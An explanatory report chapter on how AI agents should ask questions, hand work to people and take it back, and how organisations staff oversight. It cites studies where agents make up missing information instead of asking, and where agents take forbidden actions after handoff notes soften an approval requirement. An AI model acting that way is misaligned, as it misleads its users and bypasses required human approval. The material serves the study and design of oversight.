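Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of situations with 516 tasks in simulated shopping, email and payment apps. Some requests were ambiguous. Others were impossible, for instance because the requested shirt size was out of stock. In a third group, the agent had to get approval before continuing, for example after a price rise. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks.

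The researchers tested how much of the difficulty came from asking by varying what an agent based on GPT-5.5 could learn from the user. The agent completed 41.8% of the tasks under normal conditions, 78.1% when it had all the user's answers in advance, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The 41.8% figure comes from a slightly stricter count, which includes only tasks where the agent also asked every necessary question.

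On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they did ask were unnecessary. Some agents recognised that information was missing but made it up instead of asking. Others asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help, or got a useful answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. Agents that asked more questions did not reliably do better.

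In these tests, the agent could notice that something was missing. Agents are much worse at asking about rules they don't know exist. Huang and colleagues tested agents with incomplete instructions and estimated how much answers to the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they substituted the same agent's average result with complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints. The payables supervisor therefore can't count on the agent to ask about a limit she forgot to state.

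How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, averaged over five models and all types of incomplete instruction, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the three other harnesses. A company may therefore be able to change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

Agents may do better when their job is narrower. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that asks customers about their problem and routes them to the right place. Its precision and recall for passing cases to a person were both above 90%, so it made few needless transfers and missed few necessary ones. Its developers knew in advance what kinds of problems it would handle, which is seldom true of an agent with a new task every day.

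None of these studies covers the strongest current models, which may ask better questions.

### How early does the agent need the answer?

An agent can ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of timing, they removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point during the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the benchmark with the clearest results.

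| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the early answer came within the first two. Answers about inputs lost their value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of the information themselves. The samples were small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs.

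Asking late can still be worthwhile, at least if the agent can rework what it has done. In the paper's code repair results, success was 71% when the agent received the goal 90% of the way through and 46% when it never received it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If a goal was missing, the models that asked had already done much of the work before their first question.

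An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will miss many gaps, because they become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about a database task without looking at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look. An agent can find more of them by reading the relevant files or records first, then asking its questions before it acts. Reading changes nothing, so answers that come after it are still early enough. The payables agent could read all 140 invoices and their orders, ask its questions, and only then write to suppliers.

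In customer service, customers also lose patience. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that human help was much less effective once a customer had become frustrated.

### Can agents learn to ask better questions?

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, giving it 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. The method needs tasks with an existing list of gaps, which few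 companies have.

A fair test has to include tasks that need no question, because a model can easily be trained to ask more. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision in 84% of cases when complete instructions were included. Other methods asked at a similar rate but made worse decisions. *CONTRA* (2026) similarly mixes 80 complete programming tasks with 419 incomplete ones and counts how often an agent asks about a complete one.

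DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried the simpler approach of telling the model that a wrong decision costs four times as much as passing the decision to a person. Combined with more time to reason, this information raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. The same combination raised a small Qwen model's share from 62% to 79%, but neither measure helped that model by itself. A company could put the same kind of information in its agent's instructions. In the hotel case, it would say that a wrong booking costs about 27 times as much as a question.

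The researchers also trained the Qwen model on worked examples of the cost calculation. It then chose correctly in almost every case, even for a type of decision it had not trained on. But each prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to do the calculation but not to judge its own accuracy, which is the harder part in practice.

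### What a question costs the person

A question disrupts the supervisor's work for longer than the ten seconds it takes to answer. She has to stop what she is doing, recall the invoice, decide, and then find her place again. Gulati and colleagues cite two experiments on such interruptions, both of which predate AI agents. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption within a task affects how well the task turns out. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the burden of recovering from an interruption and summarized the result in their subtitle as "more speed and stress". If people make up the lost time by working faster under more stress, a manager who looks only at their output will underestimate that burden.

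Horvitz studied when to offer help with one small task. LookOut recorded how long several users spent on an email before they opened the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut bases its wait before offering help on the message's length. Horvitz also notes that unwanted help does more harm the more deeply a person is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer that help is wanted before it interrupts someone who is concentrating.

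An agent interface can use similar signals. A supervisor who has just answered an approval prompt or opened the trace is probably at a natural break, because she is already thinking about the agent's work. A question that appears while she is typing an email to the bank is more likely to make her lose her place.

Grouping questions spreads the cost of the interruption. If $12 of the $15 goes on switching tasks and $3 on answering, five separate questions cost $75, while five together cost $27. Once the supervisor has switched, another question costs only $3, and the threshold for a $400 mistake rises from 96.25% to 99.25%. The agent can therefore include smaller doubts that wouldn't justify their own interruption. But it shouldn't delay a question about the goal to collect four others, because the answer may lose most of its value in the meantime.

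The agent should also look for one question that covers several cases. If 40 invoices raise the same doubt about delivery charges, a wrong guess could cost up to 40 times as much as it would on one invoice, but the supervisor only has to answer once.

### How to word the question

For the invoice at 1:15, the agent could write:

> Invoice 4471 gives order number 1180, which belongs to two orders. Both match the invoice amount. Which order is the invoice for?
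> (a) The 2026 order, whose goods arrived last week.
> (b) The 2024 order, which the company has already paid for.
> (c) Neither, or not sure.
> The invoice is due on Friday. If there is no reply by 3 p.m., it stays on hold and the other invoices go ahead.

The supervisor can answer this with one click, without opening the ledger. The options show what the agent has already checked, and the third lets her say that both readings are wrong. Without that third option, she might pick the closer of two wrong answers.

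The supervisor also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies questions about programming tasks, separates how useful an answer would be from whether the user can give one. The supervisor knows which order the invoice belongs to, but probably not which database field holds the delivery date. According to the paper, extra questions can also fill the agent's context with irrelevant information, so a needless question may harm the agent's work as well as waste the user's time.

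Chen and colleagues saw agents apply an answer to the wrong question, so an interface that groups questions should give each one its own buttons and store each answer with its question. If an answer changes a rule, the harness should also add that answer to the intent declaration so that the agent doesn't ask again.

The last line of the message matters most when the supervisor is away. If a user doesn't respond to LookOut, it withdraws its question with an apology. It waits longer before doing so if the user is more likely to want help. An agent with a delegated task can't just withdraw its question, so it needs a default. The default should be the option that does the least damage if it is wrong, even if another option is more likely to be right. The agent may be 90% sure that the invoice belongs to the 2026 order, but a wrong payment could be hard to recover, while an invoice due on Friday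 can wait until tomorrow.

If the agent paid by default when nobody replied, it would be treating silence as consent, and asking would protect the company only when someone was there to read the question. The record should therefore show that the default applied because nobody replied, not that the supervisor chose it. On Friday afternoon, waiting also becomes harmful, so the agent should send the question to someone else who can answer it.

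## How should an agent hand work to a person and take it back?

At 1:15 the payables agent asked the supervisor which order an invoice referred to. At 2:40 it gave her another invoice to deal with herself, because an email had given a new bank account for the supplier. The two messages could look alike on her screen, but the agent still had to process the first invoice.

### What changes hands

When an agent asks a person a question, it keeps the work and uses the answer, or a default if nobody replies. A handoff transfers responsibility for the work to the person, who must take the next step, and the agent must leave the work alone until someone returns it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for agents that pass work to each other: "Communication shares information; handoff transfers operational responsibility." The supervisor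 is accountable to her company for the agent's work whether the agent asks a question or hands the work off, so a handoff transfers only the duty to act.

If she mistakes the handoff for a notice, she may assume the agent is still dealing with the invoice and leave it unhandled. If the agent carries on after she has taken over, they may both pay it. The interface should therefore name one current owner for every invoice.

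A complete handoff has seven steps. Something triggers it, and the agent chooses a recipient, makes the work safe to leave and sends a package of information. The recipient accepts the work, does what only a person can do, and may then hand the rest back.

### Before the agent lets go

An agent decides whether to ask a question by weighing the disruption of asking against the harm of a wrong guess. A handoff is better when a person has to do something beyond answering. At 1:15 the agent lacked one fact, so a question was enough, but at 2:40 somebody had to phone the supplier and decide whether to believe the email. An agent can also hand off work after repeated failures or when a customer asks for a human.

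The recipient needs the knowledge and authority to finish the case. In the example, the supervisor had no authority over bank details, so the invoice had to go on to treasury. Each extra transfer takes time and gives someone another chance to leave something out. A simple routing rule could have sent every change of bank details straight to treasury, with a copy to the supervisor. The rule should also name the person on duty, because a message to a whole department can leave everyone expecting a colleague to pick it up.

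Before the agent sends anything, it has to make the work safe to leave. It should put the invoice on hold. It should halt any sub-agents and finish recording actions under way, as it would after a user's stop command. The harness should then lock the invoice so the agent can't change it. The agent should also look for other work that depends on the same doubtful fact, such as two more invoices from the same supplier.

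Someone outside the company may be waiting too. Xu recommends telling a customer that a handoff is happening and why. But in this case the agent should tell the sender nothing, because the sender may be a fraudster, who would then learn that the message had worked.

### The handoff package

The recipient has to be able to continue without reconstructing what happened. When a user takes over a running agent, she is usually already looking at its screen, but a handoff can reach someone who was thinking about something else. The package should contain:

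- the original goal and any limits that still apply
- what the agent did, and what it tried without success
- the current state of the work
- actions that nobody can undo
- the reason for stopping
- the options still open
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody acts

Xu's handoff design includes the user's request, the conversation, partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and an explanation of what triggered the handoff. It leaves out the deadline and irreversible actions. An agent that moves money needs to include both, although a bot that only answers questions may not.

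For the 2:40 case, with invented details, the agent could write:

> Do not pay invoice 4518 or change the bank details of Orlin Pallets until treasury has confirmed the account with the supplier. The goal is to have a payment date or a recorded reason for waiting by 5 p.m. today. The agent matched the €8,640 invoice to its order and delivery record. It also searched the mailbox and the supplier's file for an earlier notice of a new account and found none. It stopped because an email received at 2:36 p.m. gives a new account and asks for payment today, and the agent may not change bank details. Nobody has contacted Orlin, and the agent does not know whether Orlin sent the email. No payment is scheduled, the ledger still has the old account, and two other Orlin invoices are also on hold. The bank sent €5,120 to the old account this morning for invoice 4390, which cannot be undone. If Orlin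 confirms the new account, treasury updates the ledger and returns the invoice to the agent. If Orlin denies it, treasury reports an attempted fraud and the old account stands. The invoice is due on Friday, and only the email asks for payment today. If nobody acts, all three invoices stay on hold.

The prohibition comes first because a busy recipient may not read much further. The package includes this morning's payment because, if Orlin really has moved banks, the old account may be closed and the bank may return the money. The last entry distinguishes the company's deadline from the sender's because a fraudster benefits when people rush.

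The agent makes no recommendation here because the treasurer could follow one out of automation bias, and one phone call will settle the matter better than the agent's opinion would.

### How much history should the agent pass on?

The package could also include the whole trace. Several 2026 experiments varied how much history one model received when it took over from another. They are only indirect evidence about people, because people read far more slowly than models and may already know the supplier.

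In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks. Three models then continued from the same files, with different amounts of information about the earlier work. Compared with a model that saw only the files, a model with the full record took 57% to 59% fewer steps at the median, and one with short notes 20% to 46% fewer. The effect on success was smaller. The full record raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, while notes produced a statistically significant gain for only one model.

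The full record also made the successor's first prompt longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 with notes. A person reading at ordinary speed would need roughly an hour for the longer prompt and seven minutes for the shorter one. An hour of reading would cancel much of the benefit for an €8,640 invoice.

If a handoff has to be short, the agent should write a structured note rather than just forward the latest messages. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models either the end of a transcript or an equally long note of the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. On 739 synthetic tasks that required the model to continue the work, five of the six scored higher on average with the note. The comparison was slightly biased towards the note, because in one type of task only the note's writer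 knew which fields the answer had to contain. Every model did better with the complete history than with either short version. Even with the complete history, the best model met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks.

More history can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through coding tasks. The model taking over always got the edited files, but it received either the full history or none.

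| Who took over | Tasks solved with full history | Tasks solved with the files only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger Claude model, from a weaker one | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Stronger GPT model, from a weaker one | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Weaker Claude model, from a stronger one | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Weaker GPT model, from a stronger one | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Stronger models did better without the weaker model's history, perhaps because seeing it led them to repeat the same mistakes. With the Claude pair, discarding all the earlier work and starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full history. KC and Budathoki's seemingly opposite results come from comparing different ways of informing the same successor, not from pairing weak models with strong ones.

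*AgentBaton* (2026) tested handoffs between models in which the new model could look up the history in a log file instead of receiving it all at once. When the new model was more capable than the old one, this was generally at least as accurate as passing on the full history, and in most cases cheaper. An expert who takes over a case from a stuck agent may be in the same position as the more capable model. She needs to know what the agent has changed, but its theories could mislead her. That is a reason to put completed actions and verified facts in the handoff package and keep the agent's reasoning behind a link.

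### How a guess becomes a fact

A short package can also sound more certain than it should. Suppose the agent thinks Orlin has probably changed its bank account. Its summary might read "Orlin has changed its bank account", and the new number might already be filled in on the form. The treasurer can't tell whether the agent had proof or was guessing.

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for the way a model's uncertainty gets hidden when its output passes to the next step. Before it acts, a model may have several plausible readings, but the next step usually takes a single value, so a near-tie and a certainty produce the same entry in the form. The tidy format also makes the entry look as if someone has checked it.

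Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state along with its output. In their test with a small model, this preserved more of the uncertainty than a score or a written explanation did. A person can't read that state, so a more useful point here is Shi and colleagues' criticism that a confidence score indicates how doubtful something is, but seldom why or what to do about it. Telling the treasurer "nobody has contacted the supplier" would help more than "70% sure". For each important claim, the package should give the source and state whether anyone has confirmed the claim. For example, it is a fact that the email gives a new account, but still a guess that Orlin has a new account.

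Requirements can weaken in the same way. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), one agent correctly noticed that a task lacked a required approval, and a second agent then saw a handoff note but not the full policy. The second agent never took the forbidden action when the note kept the requirement intact, but took it in 60.8% of runs when the note left the approval for someone else to deal with later. In one illustration, a missing security review became "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline.

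Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring four facts: that the agent must stop, what condition it is waiting for, who can settle the matter, and what it may do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also brought the rate to zero, while adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4%.

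The size of these effects partly reflects the second agent's instructions, which were to obey an explicit stop and treat a caveat as optional. A treasurer might take "approval is still missing" more seriously, but a hurried one might not, and writing "do not pay until" instead of "note that the account is unconfirmed" takes no extra effort.

The recipient can also make up for a poor note. When Sun and colleagues told the second agent to check for authorisation before acting, it took the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, even though the notes were as bad as before.

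### Accepting the work

The handoff is complete only when a person accepts the package. Until then, the agent should keep the invoice on hold, send a reminder and, if necessary, try the next person on the list. After acceptance, the interface should show the new owner's name.

Based on the vendors' documentation, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) reports that products already pass on a good deal of context.

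| Product | What the human recipient gets |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The conversation history and relevant variables, which are pieces of data the agent has stored |
| Intercom Fin | An AI-written summary of the conversation so far, if the company has set up a workflow that adds one |
| Salesforce Agentforce (email) | The complete conversation history, in the same email thread |

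Zhu and colleagues found no sign in this documentation that any of the three checks whether the recipient has understood. A person may reply to a long email thread after reading only the last message. Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which recipients explain the scope of the work, apply what they know to it and name the open questions. They also warn that someone can repeat a summary correctly without fully understanding it, and that the check should be in proportion to the responsibility involved.

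For an invoice on hold, one question would probably be enough. When the treasurer clicks "accept", the screen could ask which phone number she will use to reach Orlin. Her answer shows whether she understands the main danger, and if she enters the number from the suspicious email, the software can warn her before she calls.

### How long does a person need to take over?

Researchers have measured handoffs most precisely in driving. A partly automated car asks its driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from an analysis of 520 takeover cases. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so a single standard time would be misleading.

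Drivers also take longer to regain control of a car than to respond to a takeover request. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an experiment in which drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to respond, and the slowest took 5.55. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and in one case 21.20 seconds. A prompt response is therefore a poor indicator of when a driver will be in control.

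*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies to find what affects how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something else.

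Drivers who get more warning generally take longer to respond but perform better afterwards, so a faster response isn't necessarily better. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers responded, not how well, and that its averages hide drivers who were much slower. Those drivers matter most because collisions happen at the slow end of the range.

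Some warnings come too late for almost anyone to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lane in situations beyond their limits. The takeover request came 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did, about a fifth of the average takeover time.

The specific number of seconds doesn't apply to office work, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a treasurer has to work out the situation from records, which may take minutes. The treasurer usually has those minutes because an invoice can stay on hold. But an agent that reports a suspicious payment one minute before the bank releases it gives too little warning, as those two cars did. If the agent can't hold a payment, it has to raise the problem early enough for a person to read the package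 and act.

Two other findings probably apply to office work too. Clicking "accept" shows only that the treasurer has seen the request, so the click shouldn't start a countdown to an automatic payment. If practice helps drivers, rehearsing a handoff before the first real one may also help office staff.

### What hospitals learned from shift changes

A hospital handoff is closer to the payables case, because one professional passes on unfinished work with a history, open tasks and things that might go wrong. I-PASS is a standard structure for these conversations, named after its five parts.

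| Part of I-PASS | What it could mean for the Orlin invoice |
| --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Possible fraud, payment on hold |
| Patient summary | The invoice, the email and what the agent has done |
| Action list | Call Orlin on the number already on file |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What to do if Orlin denies sending the email or can't be reached |
| Synthesis by receiver | The treasurer says what is on hold and what she will do next |

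*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) examined 10,740 patient admissions to the children's wards of nine hospitals, before and after junior doctors began to use the I-PASS handoff program. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The spoken handoff took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

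The study had no control group, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the drop. But the rate of unpreventable adverse events did not change significantly, so a general improvement in patients' health is a less likely explanation. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

The hospitals also trained the doctors, had senior staff observe handoffs and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going. The study can't separate the effects of these measures from the effect of the five-part checklist, so a company that adds five fields to a form without training anyone has little reason to expect a 23% drop in errors.

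Handoffs from an office agent could also be harder than handoffs between doctors. Doctors hand over at a planned time to a colleague with similar training, who can ask questions and hear hesitation in the other's voice. An agent may hand over at any moment to someone busy with other work, and its written replies can sound equally confident whether or not it knows the answer. The contingency plan and the receiver's own summary still seem worth copying, because they make both sides think about what happens next.

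### Transfers from customer-service bots

For customer service, the most useful evidence is about when to hand off. In the Alibaba experiment, human help did less for customers who were already frustrated. This supports handing off early, but it doesn't show what the agent should pass to the staff member.

Companies may have an incentive to hand customers over to staff late. Xu says many in the industry believe that a high handoff rate means the AI has failed. If a manager judges a bot by how few conversations it passes on, its developers have a reason to let it keep trying while the customer gets angrier. Managers should also judge the quality of the transfers, for example by counting how often staff ask customers to repeat something they told the bot.

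The timing result applies to suppliers waiting for an answer about a late payment, but less to the many invoices nobody is asking about. With those invoices, the recipient can read the package before contacting anyone, whereas a customer in a live chat expects an immediate reply.

### How CHAP represents these events

A company has trouble following a case from one system to another if every product records handoffs in its own way. CHAP, the draft standard that Shahid and colleagues published in June 2026, is a protocol, an agreed format that different programs can use to exchange messages. A program called the Coordinator checks each message, passes it on and adds it to a permanent log. CHAP has separate message types for three events that are easy to confuse.

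An agent abstains by declaring that it should not decide and giving a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or limited authority. The Coordinator then opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. The Orlin invoice would fall under limited authority. The categories also help managers, because frequent abstentions for insufficient evidence may mean the agent needs access to another system.

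CHAP calls a short question during a task a "whisper". Each whisper includes the possible answers, a deadline and the default if nobody replies. In one of Shahid and colleagues' invented examples, an agent asks the personnel department whether parental leave is the same for adoption as for birth. The possible answers are yes, no and "needs case by case", which is the default if nobody replies by five o'clock. The agent keeps the task throughout.

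A shift handoff does move the task. The person leaving proposes the handoff, lists the tasks and notes their status, next steps and obstacles. When the incoming person accepts, the Coordinator reassigns the tasks. In another invented example, a support team hands over three customer cases at 3 a.m. The team warns in its note that an agent's draft reply quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as it stands.

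That warning is in the middle of an ordinary paragraph. Given what Sun and colleagues found, it should have its own field that blocks approval until someone clears it. The example also sends all three cases to a whole shift, which is safe only if one named person then accepts each case.

CHAP is a draft, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs pilots and comparative studies, so nobody yet knows whether it reduces errors. Like a signature, its log can't show that people read what they accepted.

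### Handing the work back

The treasurer calls Orlin on the number already on file, and the company confirms that it has changed banks, so she updates the ledger. She should also record how she confirmed the account while she still remembers the call, because otherwise the agent and any later auditor will see only a changed account number.

If the agent receives only the number, it might wrongly conclude that emails about new bank accounts are reliable, or that it may now release every payment to Orlin. In the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, weaker models that took over from stronger ones solved about five percentage points fewer tasks when they received the edited files without the history. This evidence is again indirect, but it suggests that an agent taking work back from an expert benefits from her reasons as well as her results.

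When a person changes an agent's draft, a CHAP record contains the exact difference, the reason and a few searchable tags. An optional field shows whether the person reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. If treasury often rewords an agent's letters, the agent may need a better template, but if treasury often reverses its decisions, the agent may lack a rule or a source. Shahid and colleagues caution that reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent, so a company shouldn't treat every correction as the right answer when it trains or adjusts the agent.

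For the Orlin invoice, the handback could read:

> Invoice 4518 returns to the agent at 3:50 p.m. Treasury entered a new bank account for Orlin Pallets because Orlin confirmed the account by phone, on the number already on file. The agent may now schedule invoice 4518 and the two other Orlin invoices on hold, each for its due date. It still may not change bank details for any supplier. This morning's payment of €5,120 to the old account stays with treasury, which is tracing it.

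The last entry matters because a handback can cover only part of a case. If the agent noticed the missing €5,120 and sent it again, Orlin might receive it twice.

The agent may resume only when someone with authority over the work has explicitly returned it. A change in the ledger isn't enough, since the treasurer may update the account first and still want to check the invoice. Silence isn't enough either, because she may have gone into a meeting. If she has the invoice for too long, the harness can remind her but shouldn't take it back by itself.

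The harness should first make the agent reread the ledger, the invoice and its own authority limits, as it should after a direct takeover. The agent should then state what it is about to do, for example "schedule €8,640 to Orlin's new account for Friday". This is the receiver's summary from I-PASS, with the agent now as the receiver. The supervisor can compare it with the handback, and the harness can check the account number against the ledger without her help.

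The treasurer's confirmation covers one account. If another email about Orlin's bank details arrives next week, the agent has to hand that over too, even though the last one was genuine.

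## How do organisations staff oversight, and what does the law require?

So far, one supervisor has looked after one agent. If that agent works well, the company will probably want her to look after several, and their questions, approval prompts and handoffs will all take up her time.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can operate with a measure they call fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on commanding robot swarms, credits it to Olsen and Goodrich. The formula is

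FO = NT/IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. While one robot works alone, the person has time for NT/IT interventions with others, so they can supervise NT/IT + 1 robots in total. If each payables agent can work alone for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the supervisor can look after 25/5 + 1 = 6 agents.

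Experiments with robots have produced very different values for fan-out. In a search task with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), and the researchers who found this suspected that the limit depends heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a rescue task for a robot that could plan, and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the robot that could plan took up about 43% of its operator's time, and the other about 60%. A company therefore can't use a number from robotics, but it can measure NT and IT for its own agents.

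For office work, the formula tends to overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. If the supervisor needs three minutes to recall each case before she spends five minutes on it, IT is eight minutes and she can supervise only four agents. NT is also hard to know when errors give no visible sign. The agent appeared to be working normally while it sent four mistaken complaints, so its neglect time that morning was shorter than anyone thought.

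The formula is least useful for very reliable agents. An agent that needs five minutes of help once in an eight-hour day has a fan-out of 96. But someone overseeing 96 agents wouldn't know any of them well enough to settle a case in five minutes.

A supervisor can save time by sending one instruction to several agents, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out for robots. For example, if the warehouse's records are late, the supervisor can tell all six agents at once.

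### What happens when cases pile up

Fan-out also assumes that each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes with another. In practice, several may need her at once, and then some have to wait. Queueing theory gives the average wait. Suppose one reviewer could handle μ cases an hour if she never ran out of them, and λ cases an hour arrive. If both the gaps between arrivals and the time per case vary at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), a case waits on average

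W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

before she starts on it. With five-minute cases, μ is 12.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Cases that wait more than an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 11% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 34% |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing | Eventually all |

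Increasing a reviewer's load from 10 to 11 cases an hour more than doubles the wait. The 17% of the day when the reviewer is free keeps the queue short, though a manager might mistake it for room to take on another agent.

These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty every morning would do somewhat better. But the formula assumes that cases arrive independently, and agents' cases often share a cause, which makes performance worse. For example, one late delivery record can produce 20 cases in a minute.

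A long queue also tempts reviewers to read less. If the reviewer with 11 cases an hour cut her time on each from 5 minutes to 4 minutes 36 seconds, the average wait would fall from 55 minutes to 25. A chart of waiting times would show a large improvement even if she saved those 24 seconds by not checking the account number. A company that measures waiting times should therefore also measure missed errors.

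Having reviewers share a queue is a safer way to shorten waits. If two reviewers each get 10 cases an hour in separate queues, cases wait 25 minutes on average. If they take the same 20 cases from one queue, the average wait falls to about 11 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Urgent cases still need to go first. If the bank will release a suspicious payment in half an hour, an 11-minute average doesn't guarantee a review in time, because some cases wait much longer.

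### How developers oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that much of the work of oversight happens before and after the run, whereas the formulas represent oversight as a series of interventions. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work.

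The first is control in advance, such as listing what the agent may never delete or maintaining a file that explains the project to it. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others used the default settings. The second is co-planning, which included splitting the task into small pieces and sometimes writing the most important lines of code for the agent. One developer warned that an agent left alone can make a technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the same project.

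Developers rarely used the third form of oversight, monitoring the agent as it worked. Most never read its reasoning closely, and they took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When a run went wrong, one developer found that redirecting the agent didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

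The fourth form, reviewing the finished work, came up most often in the interviews. One developer approved every line in important software, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Agents made review harder, because developers didn't know code they hadn't written. One spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each time an agent fixed something, careful reviewers had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts.

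This repeated reading should count as interaction time (IT). If a developer counts only the minutes spent answering an agent's questions, the fan-out formula will greatly overestimate how many agents the developer can supervise.

### Four shortcuts

To keep up with the reviewing, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
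- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but the shortcuts carry different risks. Passing tests are better evidence than the plan, which the agent may not have followed. The last shortcut seems the most dangerous because it removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a problem. One participant, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

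Another participant gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed. This works only if the agents make different mistakes. If a delivery record wrongly shows goods as missing, two accounts payable agents that read it will agree on the wrong answer.

The sample is small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, all had experience with agents, and most worked for technology firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Their tasks were small, which made monitoring less necessary than on a run that lasts all day. The researchers structured the interviews around what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. The results are based on what people reported doing and don't measure how many errors they missed by taking each shortcut.

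The payables supervisor could not copy the developers' routine in full, because payments and letters take effect before any final review.

### Who does what

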